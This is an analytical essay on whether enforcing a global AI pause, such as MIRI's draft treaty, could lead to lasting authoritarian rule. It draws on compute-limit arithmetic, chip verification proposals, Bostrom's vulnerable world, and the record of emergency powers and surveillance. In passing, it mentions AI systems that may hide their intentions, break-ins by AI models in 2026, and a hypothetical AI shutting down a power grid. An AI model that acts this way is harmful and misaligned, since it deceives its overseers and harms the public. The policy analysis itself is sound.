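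Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but judge this risk smaller than the one on the current path, where governments could use advanced AI for mass surveillance and police repression. They also expect the agreement to mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and exposing some sensitive information during inspections. They concede that the political will does not yet exist. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has asked for a much milder agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

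### Why a fixed limit may need tightening

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less compute by improving model designs, training methods and data. A fixed limit on training compute therefore allows more capable systems every year, and an authority that wants to hold capability constant has to keep lowering the limit.

Suppose that a system needs *N* chips today and that the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. With the same kind of chip and the same training time, the number of chips needed after *t* years is

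*N* / *r*^*t*.

If *N* is 10,000 and *r* is 3, the system needs about 3,333 chips after one year, 1,111 after two, and 41 after five.

The result depends heavily on *r*, and nobody knows *r* very precisely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates from models from 2012 to 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes *r* about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. An older estimate for image recognition, by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI in 2020, gives about 1.7. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had risen to about 4. All these figures predate the models of 2026.

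| Yearly factor (*r*) | Basis | Chips needed after 5 years, starting from 10,000 | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Ho and colleagues, low end | about 500 | 11 |
| 2.8 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | about 58 | 6.3 |
| 3 | Round figure | about 41 | 5.9 |
| 4 | Amodei's guess | about 10 | 4.6 |
| 5.3 | Ho and colleagues, high end | 2 or 3 | 3.9 |

If *r* is 3, MIRI's training limits would become outdated fairly quickly. A system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 after a little over four years, so training a system that is now at the legal maximum would no longer require approval. To prevent this, the Executive Council would have to cut the upper limit by a factor of 243 within five years. If the limit on chips also fell threefold a year to keep its original margin of safety, it would drop below a single H100 after about two and a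 half years. Inspectors would then have to take an interest in people who own one powerful chip, and there are many more of them than there are large data centres.

This may be too pessimistic. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested many of the improvements separately and found that the most important ones save far more compute in large models than in small ones. They conclude that small models have progressed much more slowly than people had assumed. A limit that keeps models small might therefore also prevent much of the progress that would undermine it, in which case 41 chips would be too low a figure. A system trained with little compute also still needs chips to run, and running thousands of copies at once takes more of them. Finally, the estimates of *r* come from years in which companies could research whatever they liked with rapidly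 growing amounts of compute.

The last of these points is the reason for the limits on research. They are supposed to make *r* smaller. If they reduced it from 3 to 1.3, say, the system in the example would still need about 2,700 chips after five years, and it would take about 25 years for 16 chips to be enough. This means that the limits on research might do more to make a long pause workable than the limits on chips, which get most of the attention. (AI that can do research itself would push *r* the other way, and this is one reason why both MIRI and the sponsors of the American bill want to stop the automation of AI research.)

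Limits on research are also the hardest part to enforce without intruding on people. Scher and colleagues want to restrict only work that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. That is narrower than a ban on AI research, but somebody still has to decide which ideas are forbidden. Inspectors can count chips, but to find out what a mathematician is working on, they have to interview the mathematician or rely on colleagues to report it.

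American nuclear secrecy law is a loose precedent. Since 1946, it has treated information about weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in private work. But most people who did nuclear weapons research worked for governments. AI researchers work for companies and universities all over the world and publish much of what they find, so a similar rule would affect far more people and change their work much more.

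If an authority regulated chips but not research, *r* would stay high and officials would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. To leave small computers alone for decades, it would have to restrict research tightly. A pause of two or three years could probably avoid the worst of both kinds of control, because the limits would not have time to fall very far.

### Are chips like uranium?

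People who favour controls on chips often point out that the world already controls uranium. Governments license its sale and enrichment, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit the plants, and few people think of this as a police state. If the comparison holds, enforcing a long pause might take no more power over ordinary people than nuclear inspections do.

Critics reply that uranium and chips differ in a way that matters for freedom. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and once inspectors have confirmed that a power station is using its fuel to generate electricity, nobody has to check how people use it. AI chips are themselves general-purpose. A hospital can analyse scans with the same chips that a company uses to train a language model, so an inspector who wants to separate legal from illegal uses has to look at what the users are doing. On this argument,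 controlling chips closely means watching the people and businesses that use them, and whoever runs the system gains power over a resource on which much of the economy depends.

The physical difference between uranium and AI chips supports the critics. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations use fuel with 3% to 5%, and weapons usually need around 90%. An inspector can measure that percentage with an instrument, without asking what the uranium is for, but a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one forecasting the weather.

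How many people this would affect depends on the limits. Under MIRI's original numbers, someone with a laptop or a gaming computer would be far below the threshold of 16 H100s. Existing chatbots would run on chips in monitored data centres, but inspectors would at first need to know only whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. They would not need to read the conversations. A university department with 32 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility and get permission for any training run above 10^22 operations. So the claim that chip controls must intrude on everybody is too strong for these limits, at least once the authorities have found the existing chips. It becomes more plausible if the limits have to fall year after year.

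New technology might let inspectors check compliance without learning much else. Yonadav Shavit proposed such a system in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in the chip's memory, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would then take a sample of chips and use computers that both sides trust to check that the snapshots match the record and that the training run obeyed the rules. The system is meant to keep the developer's model and data confidential, and it would not apply to consumer devices.

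A system like Shavit's could enforce a rule about quantity, such as a limit of 10^24 operations, because inspectors could confirm the total without knowing what the model was for. It would help much less with a rule about purpose. Nobody has found a reliable way to identify only the dangerous uses of a chip while keeping all the others private, and some people who looked hard for one have concluded that it probably doesn't exist. This is a good argument for using numerical rules where possible. The American bill instead forbids six traits, which a regulator can check for only by examining what a system can do (though examining a company's model is less intrusive than examining its customers).

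This kind of verification is also unfinished. Shavit's proposal depends on solving several technical problems, including how to prove that a training record is genuine. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would allow more kinds of legitimate use with fewer inspections. Until these exist, their inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips, so a pause that started soon would begin with the more intrusive method. The mechanisms could also be misused. If a chip can block some computations, whoever controls its settings may be able to make it block others, so it matters a lot whether one government could do this alone.

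Chips are easier to control than uranium in another respect, because many countries have uranium in the ground but very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines that TSMC needs. Officials could get most of the information about where new chips are going from a handful of businesses. The largest data centres are also easy to spot, since each uses as much electricity as a city. As long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips, a government could therefore enforce a limit mainly by supervising a few very large companies, which requires much less power over individuals than the uranium argument suggests.

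This advantage covers new chips much better than old ones. Companies have already sold millions of AI chips, and MIRI's plan would send intelligence agencies and police to find them, which is probably its most intrusive early step. The advantage may also shrink, since China is investing heavily in its own chip industry and other countries would like to do the same. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that chips will spread and supply bottlenecks will loosen. If they are right, a later ban would require more searching, in more places, than one that starts now.

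## Could enforcement turn into lasting authoritarian rule?

A long global ban would need inspectors, police powers and sanctions. None of these amounts to tyranny, and tyrannies can fall. A ban would lead to a tyranny that nobody could remove only if several things went wrong in a row. The table gives an invented probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | What has to happen | Chance | Running total |
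|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Governments set up a strict enforcement regime | assumed | 100% |
| Reach | The regime covers all or nearly all of the world | 50% | 50% |
| Misuse | The people who run it turn its powers to other ends | 30% | 15% |
| Failed correction | Elections, courts, rival states and revolts do not stop them | 30% | 4.5% |
| Permanence | The result lasts, with almost no chance of recovery | 20% | 0.9% |

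The table assumes the regime has already been created, because a legislator voting on a strict regime wants to know what follows if it passes. No single remaining step looks very unlikely, but the chance that a regime goes through all of them is only about 1% (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.009). This result is sensitive to the estimates, and would rise to 3.6% if misuse and failed correction each had a 60% chance.

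These numbers also imply a lot of harm short of permanent tyranny. In about 14% of cases, the regime is global and its officials abuse it, but people eventually recover. Some of those cases would be global catastrophes. The table also leaves out abuses by regimes that never became global.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right total only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and people rarely estimate them that way. Suppose that half of possible futures have healthy political institutions and half do not. In the healthy half, misuse, failed correction and permanence have chances of 10%, 10% and 5%. In the unhealthy half, the chances are 50%, 50% and 35%. The averages are still 30%, 30% and 20%, so somebody who estimated each step separately would still get 0.9%. But the true total is 2.2%, and nearly all of it comes from the unhealthy futures, where the same weak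 courts and frightened public make every step more likely.

Making enforcement depend on more than one country can lower the total risk of lasting authoritarian rule. A regime that the United States and China ran jointly would probably reach further than one that either ran alone, but each would have a reason to stop the other from capturing it.

### Why a pause might not stay temporary

In 2023, Matthew Barnett put the chance at 10% to 50% that society would impose legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end. A legislature could pass such a ban openly, extend a pause that was meant to be short, or write safety rules so strict that nobody can meet them.

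Barnett expects governments to extend a pause by default. If the pause ends only when developers prove their systems are safe, it may never end, because nobody knows how to prove that a system isn't hiding its intentions. Ending a pause also becomes more frightening the longer it lasts, because unused chips pile up and capabilities could jump almost overnight once training resumes. Governments that foresee this jump may prefer to keep waiting.

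A long pause on advanced AI would give countries an incentive to break it. Governments have repeatedly tried and failed to get rid of tax havens, because a country that sets low taxes attracts other countries' money. A country that built advanced AI while the rest of the world abstained might gain far more than any tax haven does. Barnett concludes that a long pause would probably need a world government, and that creating one might mean war with countries that didn't want to join.

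Barnett then argues that this government would have to watch almost everyone, because training keeps getting cheaper. On one estimate of the brain's computing power, about 10^24 operations should eventually be enough to train human-level AI, and in 2023 that much computing cost around $1 million. If the price of computing keeps halving every two or three years, an international ban that made chips about ten times more expensive would lose its effect within roughly a decade. Better training methods often come from small groups sharing ideas, so preventing these advances would mean policing what scientists tell one another. Barnett thinks a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he admits this is uncertain.

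Barnett's argument shows at most that a long pause would *need* a police state. A government that learned this could build one, but it could also end the pause or let it fail. If governments would choose the police state only one time in ten, his argument mostly implies that pauses would fail. Barnett recognises that people can read his point as a claim about feasibility or about harm, and says that it counts against campaigning for an indefinite pause either way.

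Barnett says less about permanence. He argues that distrust and corruption could outlast a pause, much as political attitudes from communist East Germany outlasted the country, and that after centuries people might come to see a lack of technological progress as natural and desirable. But he does not find permanent stagnation particularly plausible. He would also prefer a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of showing that, partly because GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, seemed to grasp moral nuances about as well as an ordinary adult. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 weaken that reason for confidence.

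Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the same debate, calls permanent global tyranny an existential catastrophe and thinks the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would make it unacceptably likely. She also thinks governments will probably never agree to an effective global pause, and that their failure to agree would make global tyranny less likely. Belrose relies on Barnett and Quintin Pope for the details of the danger of tyranny, and most of her own argument is about other ways a pause could backfire.

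### Starting when democracies are weakening

One critic, who advised the American government on chip export controls, argues that this is an especially dangerous time to put anyone in charge of the world's compute because of democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of elections, courts, the press and other checks on an elected government. Politicians who were already trying to escape those checks could use control of compute to make their own position permanent.

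There is some evidence that democracy is in retreat. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites figures from V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy. V-Dem classifies about half of the world's countries as autocracies and a fifth as closed autocracies, where citizens cannot vote for their party leaders or legislators. It classifies every country before 1849 as an autocracy. Democracy has spread widely since then, but the world is slightly less democratic than it was 20 years ago.

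Democratic backsliding makes both misuse and failed correction more likely, so the overall risk is higher than it would seem if the two were treated as independent. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the Executive Council would begin with two members, one of which, China, is already a one-party state, so the rules can't assume that every government applying them will answer to voters.

Democratic backsliding is less clearly a reason to delay a ban. Nobody knows when democracies will recover, and a later ban may need more intrusive enforcement because chips will have spread. The argument more directly supports giving less power to any one official and preferring milder controls where they would be enough. The critic accepts some export controls and some rules requiring compute suppliers to check who their customers are.

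The same critic thinks a permanent authoritarian society could be worse than extinction, because it could contain vast suffering. If so, a calculation that treats the two as equally bad would understate the harm of lasting tyranny. But most people don't think every dictatorship is worse than extinction, so the comparison depends a lot on what the regime is like.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Barnett takes his picture of a global police state from Nick Bostrom, who described one while arguing that humanity might need it. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls so far have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back, and the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

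Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes", a scenario in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and a battery. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. A government that discovered the easy method might ban nuclear physics, but it could not explain why without giving away the secret, and scientists elsewhere would find it anyway. After a few cities had been destroyed, it might try to confiscate glass and batteries. Even Bostrom's optimistic version includes abandoned cities, informers, police raids on homes and executions on the spot.

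Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He says the world is in this condition because states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

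If one person in a million would use an easy weapon of mass destruction and could not be deterred, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. Bostrom thinks that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe. Restricting materials works only if the materials are scarce. The remaining option is to stop people before they act, which he illustrates with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious activity, and officers watch the flagged recordings and can send police. He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of the world's output. Every country would have to take part, because one that refused could shelter the attackers.

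He also briefly describes the dangers. Despots could use the same tools to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life. If the wrong ideology or interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even a system that stayed switched off would make oppression more likely, since somebody could later turn it on, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

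Waiting for a clear threat before building such a system could leave too little time, because construction would take years and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Bostrom suggests preparing the system in advance and requiring several independent parties to approve each use, which would make misuse harder. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might even reduce the risk of totalitarianism, if it replaced a reckless one that governments would otherwise start during a crisis. The same could be true of AI controls, depending on how likely governments are to panic later, which he does not estimate.

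Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommends mass surveillance, but he seems not to. He writes in his list of policy implications that civilisation "would need" worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general defence against inventions of the easy-nukes kind, which some readers take as a recommendation. As his defenders point out, this is a conditional claim about a certain class of inventions. Bostrom regards the hypothesis itself as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims to have found one reason for stronger policing and global governance, which other reasons could outweigh, and he "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". But he acknowledges leaving out almost all of the downsides, so reading him as recommending surveillance is not wildly unfair.

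Bostrom's hypothesis gives only limited support to an AI ban. He names AI as a technology that might tempt states to attack first, and the natural remedy for that is an agreement between states. His case for surveillance of individuals applies when almost anyone could cause a disaster alone, but nobody can train a leading AI model with household materials today. It would apply much more directly if training became possible on a laptop. Even then, it covers only actions that a very large majority strongly condemns, and people disagree sharply about AI research.

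### Would a world state reduce the danger?

Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer on economics and progress, argues that a world surveillance state would make humanity less safe even if dangerous inventions are coming. Part of his case is that many dangerous technologies have technical antidotes. For example, cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could limit the harm from an engineered disease without anyone monitoring laboratories. Since nobody knows the order in which inventions will arrive, he wants fast, broad progress so that the antidote comes before the danger or soon after it.

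Critics of this reply point out that inventing an antidote doesn't get it to everyone who needs it, and a vaccine has to reach billions of people while a weapon may need only one user. The reply also partly avoids Bostrom's case, since a technology only counts as a black ball if it devastates civilisation by default, and an easily available defence would prevent that.

Tabarrok's argument about the state itself is stronger, and it applies to both misuse and failed correction. A government that must prevent disaster for centuries has to stay in power for centuries, whatever its leaders first intended. It would therefore have reasons to crush dissent, blame unpopular groups for its failures, and block inventions that threatened its position as well as those that threatened humanity. It would also want powerful weapons and AI surveillance, so it might develop the technologies it forbade to everyone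 else.

Tabarrok adds that officials with the power to solve a problem may not use it. Most governments subsidise wasteful farming, even though they have the power to stop, because a small, organised group benefits. A world government could spread the cost of such favours over billions more people. He thinks the fair comparison is between flawed markets and a flawed world state, and that the world state isn't clearly better. He doesn't conclude that markets handle catastrophic risk well.

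These arguments are persuasive about a state like the one in Bostrom's illustration, but they apply less to a treaty body that inspects large data centres, which would not have an army or make everyone wear a camera. Some of Tabarrok's readers also object that strong surveillance might be needed only for a dangerous period, after which people could dismantle it. Tabarrok answers that nobody has explained how to make a state give such powers back, and that Bostrom offers no design for a state that would do so.

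Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that surveillance could increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. The effect is named after a scientist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards kill her father during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism has radicalised a significant fraction of would-be destroyers. If so, a repressive regime could cause a catastrophe even if it didn't last long. However, a novel is weak evidence for how often this happens, and Ćirković offers his ideas as additions to Bostrom's framework more than as criticisms. He recommends fighting totalitarian movements directly and mapping possible technologies in advance so that governments know which few to worry about.

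### Replies from supporters of a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the charge of tyranny in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and regulate an enormous number of things. In their view, stopping one research programme would matter a lot to the AI industry but would hardly change the overall power of the state. They point out that governments have banned chemical weapons and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism.

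According to this reply, the misuse step is weak because a ban would give officials little new power to misuse. This is convincing for rules about large data centres but less so for the rest of a long global ban, because arms treaties mostly limit what governments do with their own weapons, while an AI treaty would also restrict private companies and researchers. Under MIRI's own draft, police would search for chips and authorities would interview scientists. Past treaties show that international control doesn't always end in tyranny, but they are weak evidence about whether these powers would be misused.

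Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a ban need not be invasive if it starts now, because building a leading AI system takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. They accept that meaningful AI development might be possible on a laptop in ten years, but only if humanity lets chips and algorithms keep improving. This is their best answer to Barnett, whose warning of a police state rests on the assumption that training will keep getting cheaper. If a ban also stopped these improvements, officials would never have to monitor laptops. The disagreement is then whether governments can stop the improvements without intrusive policing, which looks fairly feasible for advanced chips but much harder for algorithms.

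The proposed treaty would also bind governments. Officials couldn't build superintelligence for themselves while denying it to everyone else, so nobody would gain the most powerful tool a tyrant could have. This makes permanent authoritarian rule less likely, but officials could still misuse inspections, prosecutions or control over chips.

Other people argue that global totalitarianism is extremely unlikely whatever governments do about AI. They find it hard to imagine Western countries accepting Bostrom-style surveillance or submitting to states that wanted it. Even if an indefinite pause required a world police state, they think people would almost certainly give up the pause before accepting one. They add that most of the benefit of campaigning for a pause comes from shorter halts and other measures, which would not require a police state.

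Barnett replies that totalitarian governments ruled Germany, the Soviet Union and China within the last century, and that about 26% of people now live in closed autocracies. Governments have also grown over the past two centuries, and Bostrom has noted a longer trend from small bands to states and international organisations. These examples show that totalitarian rule of a country is not unusual, but the other side doubts that a totalitarian government could rule the whole world. The closest precedents fell far short of that. According to 80,000 Hours, communist regimes ruled about 33% of the world's people in the mid-1980s, and the Mongols once ruled about 30%. The communist figure combines several governments, and the two largest, in Moscow and Beijing, had been enemies for two decades.

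David Manheim offers a different reply. He wants strong restrictions that last indefinitely but allow approved systems. If experts concluded that a specific kind of AI was safe, regulators could allow it while keeping other kinds illegal. Fewer people would have a motive to break such a rule, so officials would need less force to uphold it. Barnett does not object to permanent safety rules if people know how to write them, but he does object to forbidding the technology until somebody proves that it is safe.

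### What the published estimates measure

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) gave one of the few published probabilities for a lasting world tyranny. He put the chance at 5% that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He says that the answer involves guesswork, in a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes. Spread evenly over the thousand years, the 5% would come to about half a percentage point per century.

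The estimate rests partly on history. In Econlib's (2005) published highlights, Caplan grants that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler's fell within 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. He asks whether this was inherent in such regimes or an accident. If it was an accident, their short duration is little comfort, and better tools might let a future regime avoid the same end. One of his examples, also in the highlights, is a government that uses genetic testing to exclude people whose inherited traits make them likely to cause trouble.

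80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on what it calls a "highly simplified calculation", and says it is very uncertain. In its account, a totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate all or much of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. The first step is close to certain, since such regimes already exist, but the other two are harder. *Why Orwell would hate AI* (80,000 Hours, 2024) notes that even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely survived for more than a few decades.

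An estimate of "below 1%" covers a wide range of probabilities. One reader of the profile reported that its author put the chance of a regime controlling the whole world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. The reader thought a regime that controlled a sizeable part of humanity's future was considerably more likely. 80,000 Hours agrees that this smaller outcome matters. A totalitarian party that took over one great power and never lost it might be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future, and it would not need world government.

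Both estimates cover every route to a lasting tyranny, including conquest, so neither shows how much an AI ban would change the risk, which is what a critic of a ban needs to know. Caplan's concern does lend the critics some support. According to 80,000 Hours, he fears that alarm about dangers such as pandemics and advanced AI could lead governments to adopt policies, including widespread surveillance, that totalitarians could easily take over. The nonprofit shares this worry but thinks strong international institutions might also be necessary, and says it does not know how to weigh one against the other.

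If the starting risk is 0.5%, a strict global regime that doubled it would add half a percentage point, while one that multiplied it by ten would add 4.5. No published evidence settles which is closer. The multiplier would probably be small for a short pause enforced at large data centres, because officials would gain few powers over individuals and have little time to entrench themselves. It could be much larger for a ban that lasted generations and kept spreading to smaller computers, especially if one government controlled enforcement.

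## What have past bans and emergency powers done to free societies?

Nobody has enforced a global AI ban, so any estimate of how often one would end in tyranny is partly guesswork. But democracies have often given officials unusual powers to deal with a serious threat, and there are good records of what some of those officials did next. The most relevant records cover states of emergency, surveillance after the September 2001 attacks, and controls on nuclear and chemical technology.

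### Do states of emergency damage democracy?

During a state of emergency, a government may set aside some of the usual limits on its power and, for instance, rule by decree or restrict public meetings. Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found them 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Their earlier paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59% for the same number of countries and the same years, so the estimate depends a fair amount on choices in the analysis.

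Lührmann and Rooney explained the earlier version in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). V-Dem's data, which draw on the judgements of more than 3,000 experts, contained 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. They matched these cases with two sources of data on declared emergencies and adjusted for influences such as economic development and inequality. When an emergency coincided with a serious decline, democracy later collapsed 86% of the time.

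The starting risk is small, though. If all 54 cases happened in the 60 democracies, the yearly risk was about 2%, and a 75% increase would take it to 3.5%. Over ten years, the chance of serious erosion would rise from about 18% to 30%, which is still a big increase if the emergency causes it.

Declaring an emergency may not cause democratic decline, because a crisis can cause both. Take 1,000 years of democratic government, pooled from many countries, of which 200 are crisis years. Suppose that democracy starts to erode in 1% of calm years and 2% of crisis years, whether or not the government declares an emergency. If governments declare emergencies in 5% of calm years and 60% of crisis years, erosion will begin in 1.75% of the years with an emergency and 1.1% of the years without one. Emergencies will seem to make erosion 60% more likely, which is almost exactly what Lührmann and Rooney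 first found, even though they have no effect in this example. Adjusting for development and inequality wouldn't help much, because neither changes quickly from year to year.

Leaders who already want to escape democratic limits may also declare emergencies to do so. After the failed coup of 2016, Turkey's President Erdoğan used emergency decrees to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. But according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, his government had tightened its control over the courts and the media before then. The emergency seems to have sped up a decline already under way. Lührmann and Rooney themselves compare emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

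The Israeli study covers South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. Because all five had become less democratic, the study is better evidence of how emergencies do damage than of how often they do. The institute accepts that many democracies have declared emergencies and recovered, but the study can't show how many. In South Korea, President Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and ordered troops to seize the parliament building. Crowds and parliamentary staff resisted, and some of the security forces hesitated. The attempt failed overnight, and Yoon later lost his office.

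States of emergency are also too common for most of them to have ended a free society. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, count at least 137 countries that had one between 1985 and 2014. They think it is crucial to distinguish emergencies that follow natural disasters from those that follow political turmoil. An AI ban that a legislature passed after long debate would not closely resemble either kind. A ban that a president decreed after an AI system shut down a power grid might be more like an emergency that follows political turmoil, especially if people blamed a foreign government or a domestic group for the shutdown.

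### What happened during Covid?

Covid provides a somewhat better test, because the virus reached nearly every country at about the same time, regardless of the state of its democracy. Early in the pandemic, Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz (2020) rated 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline, 34 at medium risk and 47 at no risk. *An Update on Pandemic Backsliding* (Edgell, Grahn and colleagues, 2020) reported in June that most democracies had committed only minor violations of democratic standards or none.

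The violations also became less common. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* gives V-Dem figures showing that 83 states had no violations or only minor ones in the second quarter of 2021, up from 48 a year earlier. Of the 44 states with major violations by July 2021, 30 were autocracies. Courts and parliaments in many democracies cut back emergency measures, and some courts even struck down quarantine and testing rules that were useful against the virus. (A court that could stop officials from abusing an AI ban could also strike down a rule the ban needed.)

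Governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on time, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*. In the first eight months of 2020, no democracy postponed an election without agreeing on a new date.

The results were worse where democracy was already weak. Under human rights treaties, a government can formally notify other countries that it is suspending some rights. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that these notices helped restrain abuse, but not reliably where democracy was already in decline. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, cites evidence that a stronger rule of law lowered the risk of democratic backsliding, though its findings for individual countries are mixed. This fits the earlier worry about giving new powers to governments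 that are already trying to escape control.

Governments that broke democratic standards during the Covid pandemic did not clearly save lives by doing so. Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic backsliding*, found no relation between a country's violations and its reported Covid deaths, although those counts are least reliable in some of the countries with the most violations.

Research on whether governments obeyed their own emergency laws is harder to interpret. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classed 115 of 853 declarations, about 13%, as unlawful and found that autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate the constitution. But *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and more likely where the rule of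 law was stronger. One possible reason is that democracies have stricter rules to break, while an autocrat with a permissive constitution can do much worse things lawfully. The number of unlawful emergencies is therefore a poor measure of lost freedom.

Hungary shows how long an emergency can last. Viktor Orbán's government took power to rule by decree in 2020 because of Covid, then declared a new emergency in 2022 over the war in Ukraine. Topky.sk's *Stav núdze sa v Maďarsku skončil, časť opatrení zakotvili do legislatívy* reports that the government issued more than 170 decrees under the second emergency, some of which had little or nothing to do with the war. Orbán lost the April 2026 election, and the emergency ended on 14 May, according to Dayanc's *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war* (2026). Parliament made some of the decrees permanent, though mostly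 ones on matters like fuel prices and farmers' loans.

Changing the government did not end all of Orbán's emergency powers, however. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) criticises the new government for extending a "state of crisis caused by mass migration", introduced in 2016, until the end of the year, although the conditions that could justify it no longer exist. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies on the misuse of government powers*, describe a related pattern that the economist Robert Higgs called a ratchet effect, in which a crisis makes government spending rise and spending does not return to its old level afterwards.

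Emergency powers can also last for years without doing much to democracy. When the American law on export controls lapsed in August 2001, President Bush declared a national emergency to keep the controls in force. He and his successors renewed it every year until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018, which is now the legal basis for the controls on AI chips. Exporters needed licences throughout, but nobody could use those powers to close a newspaper or cancel an election. The effect of a power on democracy seems to depend more on what it lets officials do than on whether they call it an emergency.

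### Which surveillance powers ended?

*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways terrorism might weaken a democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and a populist style of politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two are more dangerous. If that is right, critics of an AI ban should worry less about a declared emergency than about permanent offices, databases and legal powers. American surveillance after 2001 is the obvious case to study.

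Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks. It gave 16 of the new powers an end date, so that lawmakers would have to reconsider them.

| Power | First end date | What Congress did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of the 16 temporary Patriot Act powers | End of 2005 | Made them permanent in 2006 | Still law |
| Seizing business records, and wiretaps that follow a suspect between phones | End of 2005 | Extended them nine times, counting short extensions | Lapsed in March 2020 |
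| Bulk collection of Americans' phone records | None, since the programme was secret | Banned it in 2015 | Ended that November |
| Searching a property and telling the owner later | None | Left it in place | Still law |
| Section 702, on foreigners' communications | End of 2012 | Passed long renewals in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and several short ones | Lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues |

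Most of the temporary powers became permanent at the first opportunity, so their end dates were a weak protection. The end dates still had some value, because Congress repeatedly debated the two remaining powers and eventually let them expire.

Delayed-notice searches spread well beyond terrorism. In 2013 the federal courts counted more than 11,000 requests for them. Most were for drug cases and 51 were for terrorism cases. This was lawful because Congress had not limited the searches to terrorism, but a voter who supported the Patriot Act because of September 11 might not have expected it.

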